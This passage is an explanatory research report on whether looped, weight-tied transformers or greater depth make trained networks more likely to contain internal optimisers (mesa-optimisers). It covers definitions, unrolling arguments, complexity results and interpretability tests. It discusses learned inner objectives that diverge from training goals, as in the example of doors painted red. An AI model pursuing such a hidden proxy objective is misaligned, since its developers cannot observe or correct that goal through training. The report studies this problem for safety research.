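# Weight-tied recurrence and added depth as sources of internal optimisation

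## What recurrence, depth and internal optimisation mean

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps. An engineer can give it more steps by adding layers, each with its own weights (adjustable numbers), or by running a block of layers repeatedly on its own output. Using the same weights at several steps is called weight tying, and a transformer that works this way is called a looped, or depth-recurrent, transformer. Looping saves memory. It also seems well suited to step-by-step procedures, some of which are searches that hold possible answers, compare them and improve them. Whether tied weights make a trained network more likely to contain such a search depends on both the architecture and what training does with it.

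### Layers and loops

A layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes on a new list of numbers called activations. Activations change with the input, but weights are fixed after training. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on example data. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

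In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token's position has its own list of activations. Attention brings information into one position from others, in proportions that the network computes from their contents. Each layer adds its result to the list at a position instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, and through it later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

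Call the layers $g_1$ to $g_p$. An untied network applies each of them once, in order, to an input $x$:

$$f(x) = g_p(g_{p-1}(\dots g_1(x)\dots)).$$

Every $g$ has separate weights. A tied network has one block $F$ and applies it repeatedly:

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, e).$$

Here $e$ is the input after its conversion into activations, $t$ counts the steps, and $h_t$ is the carried state, the activations passed from one step to the next. The $e$ inside the brackets means that the block receives the original input again at every step, which engineers call input injection or recall. The recurrent model in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) starts from a state of zeros and adds $e$ to the state before each pass. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a model that joins $e$ and the state end to end, then uses a linear map to return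 the result to the original width. The model receives $e$ at every step because the state can otherwise drift away from the input over many steps.

Some looped models do not use injection. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) fed the input in only once, as $h_0$, and then applied the block repeatedly to its own output. They also added a small learned vector at each step, different for each one, to indicate which step the block was on. A network with tied weights can therefore do different things at different steps. The block is a fixed function, but its input changes, and a state that contains a step count can switch the block from one operation to another.

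A looped model doesn't have to loop all of its layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) contrasts two language models. Ouro runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times, while Huginn runs two layers once, loops a core of four layers, and then runs two more layers once.

### Counting depth

Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, needed a way to compare networks that loop with networks that do not, and they used effective depth: the number of layers applied in sequence, counting a repeated layer each time it runs. Take a network with two layers, then a one-layer block that runs three times, then two more layers. Its effective depth is

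$$2 + 3\times 1 + 2 = 7,$$

the same as that of an untied network with seven layers, though it stores the weights of only five. With Huginn's core looped sixteen times the sum is $2 + 16\times 4 + 2 = 68$. Ouro comes to $4 \times 48 = 192$.

Models with the same effective depth can store very different numbers of weights. One of the looped models that Sesodia and colleagues trained runs a block of four layers eight times, which gives it an effective depth of 32 with 3.22 million weights. Their untied 32-layer network has 25.72 million. Comparing these two models is depth-matched because both do the same number of layer evaluations, although the untied network has about eight times the weights. A parameter-matched comparison would set the looped model against an untied network with about as many weights, which at the same width means roughly four layers. The looped model would then do eight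 times the computation. If it beat the shallower network, the extra steps alone might explain the result, so evidence about tying itself has to come mostly from depth-matched tests.

Published comparisons of recurrent and untied models do not always match depth. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, the recurrent model runs one step for each swap in a training example, so its effective depth grows with the number of swaps, while the untied model's depth is fixed. A gap between them could therefore come from weight sharing or from the extra steps on long examples.

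### Recurrence over depth and recurrence over time

In the older sense of the term, a "recurrent network" reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a state as each item arrives, $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x_{t+1})$, with the same weights at every position. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) contrasts one such network, the gated recurrent unit, with a depth-recurrent transformer, which reuses its weights along the depth of the network instead of along the sequence and has the whole input available at each pass. Schwarzschild and colleagues could therefore study depth recurrence on photographs, which have no time order.

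Recurrence over depth applies more steps of computation to the same input, while recurrence over time takes in a new piece of input at each step. A system can do both. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) sorts recurrent transformers by the axis along which they recur (depth, time step, or both) and by how many input tokens they take in per step of recurrence. The difference between depth and time recurrence matters for any claim about search. A network that recurs over depth has all its data at the start, so any later improvement comes from computation, whereas improvement in a network that recurs over time may come from the new data it receives between steps.

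### What counts as an optimiser

Gradient descent optimises a network's weights during training. The trained network might also do some optimising of its own each time it processes an input. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named this mesa-optimisation, and a model that does it a mesa-optimiser. Under their definition, the system must search internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system".

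The definition deliberately considers only a system's structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. An ordinary image classifier is likewise produced by optimisation but performs none. On their account, a tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimiser, however good its outputs.

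They were concerned about safety. Training evaluates a model's outputs on the training data, but not its internal objective directly. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward, and their behaviour differs only when the doors are painted blue. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates this concern for a general readership and adds that it is not limited to agents trained by reward, because a model that must handle very varied inputs, including one that predicts the next word, may do better by working out a good answer than by memorising one for each case.

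People have disputed the definition since it appeared, partly because of the word "search". Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* notes that one could say a sparse linear regression searches according to an objective, and that an attention layer searches too, since it scans many inputs and keeps a few. The post calls this an unhelpful way to think about transformers but grants that it may meet the letter of the definition, and it concludes that mesa-optimisation comes in degrees. NicholasKees and janus (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Searching for Search*. They can list clear cases, such as the tree search in a chess program, but they doubt that anyone knows what the general class is.

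The other part concerns what the definition leaves out. In a 2019 post in response, *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski split optimisers into two clusters. A selection process can produce any candidate in its search space, gets feedback on how good each one is, and is judged only on its final choice. A control process follows a single path through the world and cannot retry. Demski's central example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers using its sensors and probably fixed formulae, without comparing alternative flight plans. A thermostat is a simpler controller, and a plant is a far more complicated one that pursues quite elaborate ends without an explicitly represented target. A chess program belongs to both clusters. It is a controller because it cannot take back its moves in the game, and it contains a selection process because it chooses each move by comparing it with thousands of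 others.

The definition of Hubinger and colleagues covers selection only. Demski's later post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* distinguishes mesa-searchers, which run an internal search, from mesa-controllers, a wider category that includes any learned strategy that steers effectively toward an objective, even one that has only memorised useful interventions. Demski argues for worrying about both, since two systems with equal effects are equally dangerous whatever goes on inside. That is a fair point about danger, but the wider category works badly for comparing architectures. The post reports Richard Ngo's objection that it includes any highly competent policy. If nearly every network that does its job well counts as a controller, we would learn nothing about loops from finding controllers in looped networks.

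In this report, internal optimisation means a computation inside a trained network that compares or improves candidates according to an objective. This slightly loosens the narrower, search-type meaning to include methods that keep a single candidate and improve it. It still excludes iterative refinement that makes repeated small corrections to a representation without an objective.

### Five test cases

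*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* describes a continuum from brute-force search over many strategies to lookup tables. Between them, in order, are search with heuristics, methods such as Newton's that exploit the problem's structure but still iterate, calculus-like methods that go straight to the answer, and decision trees. Demski declines to draw a line anywhere on this continuum. Small examples show where a line is easy to draw and where it is not.

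A running parity count iterates but does not optimise. It determines whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The carried state holds a position in the string and one bit. At each step, the block reads the digit at that position, flips the bit if the digit is a one, and moves to the next position. The count needs every step, but later steps don't improve on an earlier candidate answer, because the bit halfway through is already the right answer for the first half of the string.

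A network could choose chess moves by looking up each position in a stored table of best moves. A person or a training process may have done an enormous search to fill the table, but using it takes a single retrieval, with no iteration or optimisation. If the entries came from a chess program, the network plays exactly as the program would on the positions the table covers, so we cannot tell from good play alone what a network does inside.

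*Gradient descent on a least-squares problem.* The input is a table of measurements $X$ and a list of targets $y$, and the task is to find the coefficients $w$ that minimise the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert Xw - y\rVert^2$. Each step computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, X^{\top}(Xw_t - y),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. This has the form of a loop with input injection: $w$ is the carried state, and $X$ and $y$ come in again at every step. It iterates and it optimises, since each step replaces a candidate with one of lower error until no lower error is available. A strict reader might object that the loop never calculates the error itself, only its slope, and NicholasKees and janus do note that people disagree on whether stochastic gradient descent counts as search. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers without hesitation. A network could also get the same $w$ from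 the formula $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$, when the inverse exists, without comparing or improving any candidate on the way. The two networks would give the same answers, and only one of them would be doing internal optimisation.

A maze can be solved by filling its dead ends with a local rule: any open square with only one open neighbour becomes wall, unless it is the start or the exit, and this repeats until nothing changes. In a maze with no closed loops, only the solution path remains. The rule iterates for as many rounds as the longest blind alley has squares, but whether it optimises is unclear. It never proposes or measures a path, and if the maze contains loops, it leaves them open even when one way round is shorter. Yet it does start with a large set of possible routes and eliminate those that cannot work. *Selection vs Control* treats a filter that rejects some options and accepts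 others as the most basic kind of selection, and NicholasKees and janus argue that good searchers often work on constraints and never write down a full solution. Schwarzschild and colleagues generated their mazes by a depth-first method that creates no loops, and computed the correct answers with Dijkstra's algorithm, which compares route lengths. A network could still match every one of those answers by filling dead ends.

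Some loops settle to a fixed point, a state that the block maps to itself, so that further steps change nothing. The model in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence* starts its loop from random noise to push training toward a fixed point that depends on the input rather than on a memorised number of steps. Such a loop looks purposeful because it reaches the same state from many starting points and returns to it after a small disturbance. By Alex Flint's definition, which NicholasKees and janus quote, a process is an optimising system if it moves predictably from a broad range of starting states to a small set of target states, despite disturbances. They object that an image classifier similarly narrows a huge range of pictures down to one label, and few people would call that search.

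Two loops can have updates of the same form and both converge, even though only one performs gradient descent. Suppose each step computes $h \mapsto Ah + b$, where the matrix $A$ shrinks the distance between any two states and $b$ depends on the input. If $A$ is symmetric, this is gradient descent with step size one on the function $\tfrac12 h^{\top}(I-A)h - b^{\top}h$. The least-squares loop is an example, with $A = I - \eta X^{\top}X$ and $b = \eta X^{\top}y$. If $A$ instead includes a rotation, so that the state spirals inward, the loop still converges, but no function has a gradient that gives this update. The loop does reduce the distance to its resting state, but so does every distance-shrinking map, and that objective is defined in terms of the resting state itself. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that a network is optimising internally. To show that, one would have to find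 that the resting state is best by some standard that the network represents or follows, and that someone can state without first running the loop.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot read an algorithm directly off a network's weights, so they rely on indirect evidence. The easiest evidence to collect is a gain in performance from extra steps. A looped network that solves harder mazes when it runs longer may be searching longer, but the parity counter, which does no searching, also needs more steps for longer strings. Extra steps may also help by widening the receptive field, the range of input pixels that can influence one output pixel, a possibility Schwarzschild and colleagues raise for their own mazes. Their convolutional layers mix each pixel only with its near neighbours, so information travels a short distance across the image per layer, and a shallow network cannot relate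 opposite corners of a maze whatever algorithm it runs. The test can also miss a search that finishes within a single pass through the block, because further passes would bring no gain.

In decoding, a researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some quantity from a network's activations at a chosen layer. Sesodia and colleagues did this for a task in which the model is given the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order and must name the node a given number of hops from a start, so the correct node at each intermediate hop is known. They fitted a separate probe for each layer and hop and tested it on rings it had not been trained on. They then subtracted the accuracy of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, to avoid mistaking the probe's ability to fit data for information in the activations. They also used the logit lens, which stops the loop early and passes the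 state through the model's output layer to show what answer it would give at that point.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. NicholasKees and janus point out that a probe for "king safety" in the chess network AlphaZero may instead be detecting something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board. A probe can also miss a search if the candidates are in a compressed form that it cannot read. An intermediate node on a ring is a partial result, like the running parity bit, so even decoding every hop perfectly would show a chain of steps but would not be evidence of optimisation. Evidence that the network compares candidates would have to include alternatives that it evaluates and drops, or a readable score that tracks how good they are.

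Causal intervention tests whether the network uses what a probe finds. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run into another and checks the output. Sesodia and colleagues took a run on one ring, replaced part of its state after a given step with the state from a run on the same ring with a different start, and let the remaining steps finish. If the answer follows the transplanted state, the later steps depend on it. This is stronger evidence than decoding, but it has limits. Features overlap inside a network, and NicholasKees and janus doubt that anyone could make a network believe the king is safe without changing its other beliefs about the board. A patch that breaks the output may have damaged something unrelated. A successful patch shows that a state matters but not what role it plays. For example, flipping the bit in the parity counter also flips the final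 answer.

The most informative intervention would change only the objective. NicholasKees and janus suggest that a general search procedure should be retargetable, with its target represented separately from the search machinery. If an experimenter could find and alter the target, and the same loop then pursued the new one, it would be hard to describe the network as a table or a counter. Few learned networks are likely to separate target from search so cleanly. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* expects a messy stack of heuristics with some search in it. It predicts that networks trained on mazes or chess will not repeat one clean procedure, partly because a network without weight tying would have to store a similar procedure separately in many layers. The post adds that its arguments would need rethinking if architectures came to use more recurrence.

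Looped transformers apply the same layers repeatedly, so they share weights across depth. Hubinger and colleagues list shared weights among the constraints that favour compact solutions such as search. Separately, they list the ability to store intermediate results among the things that make a long computation feasible. A loop may supply both, or it may supply nothing that a deep enough stack of separate layers lacks. Knowing what an architecture can express does not settle this, because many solutions fit the training data, and which one gradient descent finds depends on inductive bias, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others. The questions are therefore whether sharing weights leads training to computations it would not otherwise have found, and whether any of those computations perform optimisation.

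## What unrolling a recurrent network proves

The result of running a loop does not depend on whether the computer reads the block's weights from one place in memory or from several. An engineer can therefore write the block out $T$ times, as $T$ separate layers with identical weights, and get a network that computes exactly what the loop computed:

$$F(F(\dots F(h_0)\dots)) = g_T(\dots g_1(h_0)\dots)\quad\text{when } g_1=\dots=g_T=F.$$

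This is called unrolling. If the loop uses input injection, each copy also needs its own connection from the input. If the loop adds a different learned vector at each step, each copy adds its own vector as a constant. The idea is decades old. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* illustrates it with a three-neuron network adapted from a 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues.

The equation holds for any block and any weights, so a looped network that runs for a fixed number of steps is a special case of an untied network with the same width and effective depth.

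### Residual networks as loops

Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, used the identity to address a puzzle about the brain. The best image classifiers of the time were residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, as in a transformer's residual stream. Some had as many as 1,202 layers. The primate visual pathway has about half a dozen areas, and it recognises an image in roughly 100 milliseconds, with about 10 milliseconds for each neuron to pass on a signal. Liao and Poggio suggested that each area reuses its own circuits. They wrote the loop as

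$$h_t = K(h_{t-1}) + h_{t-1},$$

where $K$ is the part that does the work. Unrolled, this is a residual network whose layers all have the same weights.

An ordinary residual network has different weights at each layer, so the identity does not apply to it. Liao and Poggio borrow terms from dynamical systems, calling the shared version time-invariant and the ordinary version time-variant, and compare the two experimentally. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, sharing cut the number of weights from 778,186 to 187,338 and lowered the error. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it cut the number from 29.1 million to 8.4 million. Liao and Poggio report that shared networks kept most of the original performance, and that sharing always helped in the first stage of the network but sometimes slightly reduced accuracy in later stages.

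Liao and Poggio did not tie everything across steps. Their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their average and spread over many examples. Performance generally fell when all steps used the same averages and spreads, so each step was given its own set.

They then conjectured that most deep networks work well because they approximate recurrent computations. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. They show that these classification tasks need far fewer distinct weights than the ordinary networks had, which doesn't establish that those networks were carrying out a repeated procedure.

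### Storing separate layers in one loop

The converse also holds, but it costs weights. Take an untied network with layers $g_1$ to $g_L$, build a block that contains all of them side by side, and add a step counter $t$ to the carried state:

$$F(h,t)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[t=i]\,g_i(h),\;\; t+1\Big).$$

$\mathbf{1}[t=i]$ is one when the counter $t$ equals $i$ and zero otherwise, so each pass applies one layer and adds one to the counter. Starting from $t=1$, $L$ passes reproduce the untied network exactly.

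*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proved this for transformers by showing how to switch off the unwanted layers. In the feed-forward part of the block, which processes each position separately, the construction subtracts a constant so large that the hidden units of every unselected layer output zero. In the attention part, the unselected layers attend only to a dummy token at the start of the sequence, which holds only zeros. If the original has $R$ distinct layers, the looped block needs $R$ times as many attention heads and about $R$ times as many hidden units, plus a few more for the counter. The proof assumes that activations are bounded, since otherwise no constant would be large enough.

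Suppose, for example, that each layer takes in four numbers and puts out four, using a $4\times4$ table of weights and four added constants, for a total of 20 parameters. Three untied layers have 60. An ordinary loop of the same width has only 20, but it must apply the same 20 on every pass. The loop that imitates the untied network stores all 60, plus the selector. Unless the program skips the unselected layers, this loop also evaluates all three layers on each of its three passes and uses only three of the nine results.

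*Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) gives a version for plain layered networks that needs no counter. The state has three slots of four numbers each. On every pass, the first slot receives layer one applied to the original input, the second receives layer two applied to the old contents of the first, and the third receives layer three applied to the old contents of the second. The first slot is correct after one pass, and all three are correct after three. The block again has 60 nonzero weights, but full matrices of the required size have 204 entries, so the other 144 must be zero. Nothing in particular makes gradient descent find or keep that pattern, and the paper notes that its own networks use ordinary dense matrices instead.

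A fourth pass would change nothing, because each slot would recompute its value from contents that were already correct. Any plain layered network, even one that amounts to a lookup table, can therefore be rewritten as a loop that settles to a fixed point. This is another reason not to take convergence as a sign of optimisation.

At equal width and depth, untied networks can compute everything tied ones can, and usually more. A tied network can match an untied one if its block is about $L$ times as large. At a fixed depth, each design can therefore implement any algorithm the other can, given a large enough block.

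### Copying a trained loop

Suppose training has produced a looped network that solves mazes by search, keeping several routes in its carried state, scoring them and dropping the worst. An engineer copies its block into $T$ separate layers, one for each pass of the loop. For every maze, each layer produces the same activations as the corresponding pass, so the routes, scores and answer are unchanged.

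Under Hubinger and colleagues' structural definition, the unrolled copy must be a mesa-optimiser if the recurrent original is one. The copy's weights are not tied in any way that affects how it runs. Tying can therefore only affect which computation training finds, not whether that computation is optimisation when it runs.

The unrolled copy is harder for a person to modify than the original recurrent network because it stores the search procedure $T$ times instead of once. If the scoring rule is part of the weights, changing it takes one edit in the original and $T$ matching edits in the copy. But until someone makes such an edit, each candidate gets the same score in both networks. And if the objective is held in the carried state, where the block reads it at each step, a single change to the activations redirects either network.

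A stronger objection is that the copies may not stay identical if training continues after the engineer separates the layers. A tied block stops changing when the gradients from all its uses sum to zero, even if the individual gradients are not zero. Once the layers are separate, each nonzero gradient changes its own layer.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2021) in effect tested this in *Speeding up Deep Model Training by Sharing Weights and Then Unsharing*. They trained BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, with one set of weights shared by all 24 layers for the first tenth of training, then gave each layer its own copy of the weights and continued training. The loss was high while the weights were tied, dropped sharply once they were separate, and ended slightly below that of a BERT trained with separate layers from the start. After a million training steps, the model averaged 80.03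 on a set of language-understanding tasks, against 79.30 for the ordinary model.

So copies do drift, and in this case the drift helped. This does not affect the argument from copying, which is about the network before any further update, but it rules out the stronger claim that an untied network that starts as a loop will remain one. Yang and colleagues describe each layer's weights as a shared component plus a layer-specific deviation, but they measured loss and task scores, not algorithms. Their separated layers may have kept one common procedure with small variations or divided the work quite differently.

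Drift need not destroy an optimiser either. *Deep Unfolding* (2014) starts from a hand-written inference algorithm, turns each iteration into a layer, and unties the layers' weights before training. The network can still implement the original algorithm as a special case, but it can also learn to do something different at each iteration. Untying the weights also increases the risk of over-fitting, where the network fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

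### What the identity leaves open

The identity doesn't determine which solution training will reach. In the small example, gradient descent adjusts 20 numbers in the loop and 60 in the untied stack. Every setting of the 20 corresponds to a setting of the 60, but training the stack may never come close to that setting, because nothing keeps the three layers equal.

Whether tying weights changes a network's behaviour before training depends on the architecture. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) analyses networks with random weights as their width goes to infinity. In this limit, a simple recurrent network that receives its input only at the first step has the same statistics as an untied network, but tying does change the behaviour of a residual network. Transformers also have residual connections, so a result from the simplest recurrent networks may not carry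 over to them. We also can't tell from statistics at random weights what a tied or untied network will learn.

Even when a suitable loop exists, the training signal may be too weak for a model to learn it. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) constructs a looped transformer that does several steps of reasoning internally for each token it writes. Next-token prediction gives direct feedback only on the states that appear as tokens. According to the paper, pretraining alone may not be enough for a model to learn the steps in between.

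A trained block can be applied any number of times, so it defines a network for every number of steps $T$, whereas an untied stack of twelve layers defines only one. Repeating the stack's last layer would add a loop that the stack was not trained to use. The identity compares the two designs at one value of $T$ at a time, so it also leaves open whether the looped network gives sensible answers at values it was not trained on.

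### Why growing depth matters

Some mathematical results seem to give looped transformers a power that ordinary ones lack. They concern TC⁰, the class of problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. These circuits are made of simple logic gates, including majority gates, which output one when most of their inputs are one. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, but the number that must act one after another has to stay constant. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. It can do a great deal in parallel, but its longest chain of dependent steps does not get longer as the input grows.

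Some problems that look sequential are in TC⁰. For example, majority gates can count all the ones in a string at once, so finding its parity does not require a step-by-step counter. Tracking a series of shuffles of five objects appears to be harder, as does deciding whether any path joins two points in a network (graph connectivity). Under widely held conjectures, neither problem is in TC⁰, so no transformer of fixed depth can solve either of them for inputs of every length.

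Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a small growth in depth is enough for both. For the shuffles, the method is to combine neighbours in parallel. Eight shuffles become four pairs, then two groups of four, then one group of eight, so three rounds replace seven successive combinations. The grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same. A sequence of $n$ shuffles takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, which is 10 for 1,024 shuffles and about 20 for a million.

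Connectivity works by doubling the length of the paths under consideration. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if some path of at most $2^\ell$ links leads from point $i$ to point $j$. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j)\iff \text{there is a } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

A path of up to eight links consists of two paths of up to four links that meet at some midpoint $k$, and one round checks every midpoint at once. For a graph of $n$ points, the construction runs a two-layer block $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ times and has 18 more layers outside the loop. It also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, which is a million for a graph of 100 points.

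Adding width does not help in the same way as adding depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of fixed depth remains within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. If another standard conjecture holds, a transformer of logarithmic depth still cannot evaluate every logic circuit.

The constructions use loops, but the extra power comes from depth. A loop that always runs sixteen times is a transformer of fixed depth, and its problems stay in TC⁰ whether or not its weights are tied. Conversely, an untied network gains the same power if an engineer is allowed to build a deeper one for each longer input. Merrill and Sabharwal give such a family for regular languages, the class of pattern-recognition problems that includes tracking shuffles:

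| Construction | Layers for length $n$ | Layers for $n=1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|
| One looped block for every length | $8\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+9$ | 89 |
| A separate untied network for each length | $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$ | 45 |

The untied networks are shallower because each layer's weights can encode its position in the stack, whereas the looped block needs extra layers to compute from its state which round it has reached. By the same formula, an untied network with 32 layers is deep enough for strings of up to 64 symbols.

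Tying does provide a single finite set of weights that covers every input length. This matters in complexity theory because a new network for each length could have the answers to hard problems built into it, which would make the family look unrealistically powerful. It matters less for a machine with a maximum input length, because one deep enough untied network can cover every length up to that maximum. Saunshi and colleagues show that tying need not require extra depth. They compose $n$ shuffles with a single layer looped about $\log_2 n$ times, which matches the depth of an earlier construction that used different attention weights at each layer, although the width of their layer grows slowly with $n$.

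These proofs show that suitable weights exist. As *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* points out about the logarithmic result, they do not show that a network can learn those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal tested learning by training untied transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. They recorded the longest sequence that each network handled with at least 95% accuracy. Comparing the best run at each depth, they found that adding about 4.8 layers doubled that length. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. The experiment supports the claim about depth, but it did not test tying because it included no looped networks.

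These results do not concern optimisation either. The shuffle tracker builds up partial results, as the parity counter does. The connectivity procedure determines whether a path exists, without ranking paths or improving one.

### A difference in degree or in kind

Tied and untied networks can imitate each other at a fixed depth, so any difference that tying makes there must appear in the results of training. We can measure this difference by fixing a task, a training method, an effective depth, and a test for internal optimisation that relies on causal intervention rather than accuracy. We then train many tied and many untied networks from different random starting weights and keep those that solve the task. Let $p_{\text{tied}}$ and $p_{\text{untied}}$ be the fractions of the remaining tied and untied networks, respectively, that pass the test.

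Tying makes a **difference in degree** if $p_{\text{tied}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{untied}}$, or if tied networks become optimisers with less data or training, but untied networks also become optimisers at a substantial rate when given more data, width or training. It makes a **difference in kind** if $p_{\text{tied}}$ is substantial and $p_{\text{untied}}$ stays near zero however much data, width or training the untied networks get. An untied network with the loop's weights copied into each layer would still pass the test, so a near-zero $p_{\text{untied}}$ would reflect what training produces, not what the architecture can represent. No experiment can try every amount of data and width, so in practice the evidence is a trend. A gap that closes as resources grow suggests a difference in degree, and one that persists across a wide range suggests a difference in kind.

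The number of steps needs a separate criterion, because only the tied network defines a computation beyond the depth used in training. The difference is one of kind only if running the network longer with the same weights solves problems that it fails at its training depth. Being able to run more steps is not enough, since the three-slot loop can run forever but nothing changes after the third pass. To count as internal optimisation, the later steps must also keep improving candidates by the same objective as the earlier ones. An engineer could still unroll such a loop to match any particular number of steps, but no single untied stack would match it at all of them.

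## Does storing a loop once make optimisation easier to learn?

The usual argument for expecting more optimisers in tied networks is about compression. Training tends to find solutions with short descriptions, and an optimisation procedure has a short description because it repeats one cycle many times. A tied network stores the cycle once, while an untied network stores it again at every layer that runs it. If all of that is right, training should find optimisers more readily when the weights are tied.

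### Short descriptions and running time

The link between short descriptions and optimisers comes from *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second part of a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They expect almost every training method to have some bias toward simple solutions. When a task needs complicated behaviour, that bias favours a compressed way of producing it. They describe a mesa-optimiser as a highly compressed policy because it stores a way of finding good outputs instead of the outputs themselves. In one of their examples, a network is trained on a single long maze. A list of every turn gets longer as the maze does, but a general path-finding procedure stays the same size. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a network that solves all mazes, despite training on only one.

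Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that penalising description length favours mesa-optimisers and that penalising running time disfavours them, because a network with little time to compute does better if it has already learned useful rules in training. At equal effective depth, tying weights shortens the description without changing the running time.

In an untied network, each further step needs another layer with its own weights, so a longer computation also takes a longer description. Boolean circuits have the same property, because each gate works once per input and repeating a procedure takes new gates every time. In a conjecture they call speculative, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. They find it more plausible that the shortest program for a task would be an optimiser, and a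 program can contain a loop. They don't compare tied and untied networks here, but an untied network is closer to the circuit and a looped one is closer to the program.

Suppose, for illustration, that the maze has 1,000 left-or-right turns, so listing them takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that one round of a search takes 400 bits to describe, and that the search needs 1,000 rounds. A looped network can store the search in 400 bits, which is shorter than the list. An untied network needs 400,000 bits, so a preference for short descriptions would lead it to memorise the turns.

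Training on many mazes changes the comparison, because one search procedure serves for all of them while each new maze needs its own list. Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of this effect. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining possibilities. Training can spend $P$ bits on an environment with $N$ kinds of problem, each of which needs a completely different policy. Giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of optimisation of its own on each problem costs training $f(x)$ bits. Training spreads what is left over the $N$ kinds, so the total applied to each problem is

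$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the network's own contribution comes to dominate.

The model does not include tying, but tying would change $f$. Suppose that a network has room for twelve steps, that each step contributes one bit, and that training needs 50 bits to learn one step. A tied network then needs 50 bits for all twelve steps, and an untied network needs 600. The twelve steps are worth having if $12 > f/N$, which requires at least five kinds of problem in the tied network and more than 50 in the untied one. On these figures, tying lowers the variety of problems at which optimisation becomes worthwhile, but with enough variety it is worthwhile in the untied network too. This result depends heavily on the assumption that an untied network needs the full 50 bits for every step.

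### The case that every layer must learn its own step

The LessWrong post *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* defends that assumption by contrasting neural networks with evolution. A cell can use one gene to make the same protein many times, and a neuron fires throughout a lifetime, so a single mutation can introduce a structure that acts repeatedly. An ordinary network uses each weight once per forward pass (one run from input to output), so to evaluate several ideas in turn, it would need the same evaluation procedure at several depths.

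The author argues that gradient descent has no mechanism for coordinating those copies. It changes each weight in the direction that would help if every other weight stayed fixed, so separate layers would arrive at one repeated procedure only by a big coincidence. On this view, Hubinger and colleagues overlooked that an untied network has to store each iteration of an optimiser separately, whereas a programmer can write one compactly with a loop.

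In a footnote, the author limits the claim to networks without loops and expresses somewhat more worry about networks with them. The objection to optimisers in ordinary networks is therefore also an argument that weight tying matters. If the objection is correct, untied networks should rarely contain many-step optimisers, and the obstacle does not apply to looped networks.

An ordinary transformer reuses its weights across token positions, but it does so in parallel. A layer's result at one position doesn't pass through the same layer again at the next, so this reuse cannot improve a candidate step by step. A language model does loop when it writes a long answer, because it reads the tokens it has already written before producing the next one. A reply under the post points out that a model can search across those passes. The author agrees, and restricts the argument to search within a single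 pass.

Partway through drafting the post, the author found a paper reporting that transformers learn to run something like gradient descent internally, concluded that the thesis was false and stopped writing. In a note at the top, the author revived the thesis because the result concerned a simplified one-layer transformer trained on very particular problems. That is a fair limit on how far the result generalises. A one-layer network also couldn't show whether separate layers learn the same procedure. But the author doesn't address, in the note, a reply further down the page that one optimisation step may be useful without the others.

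### Whether training counts weights

The compression argument depends on something biasing training towards networks with fewer distinct weights. Plain gradient descent has no such bias. An untied twelve-layer network stores twelve sets of weights whether or not they are equal, and making them equal does not in itself lower the loss.

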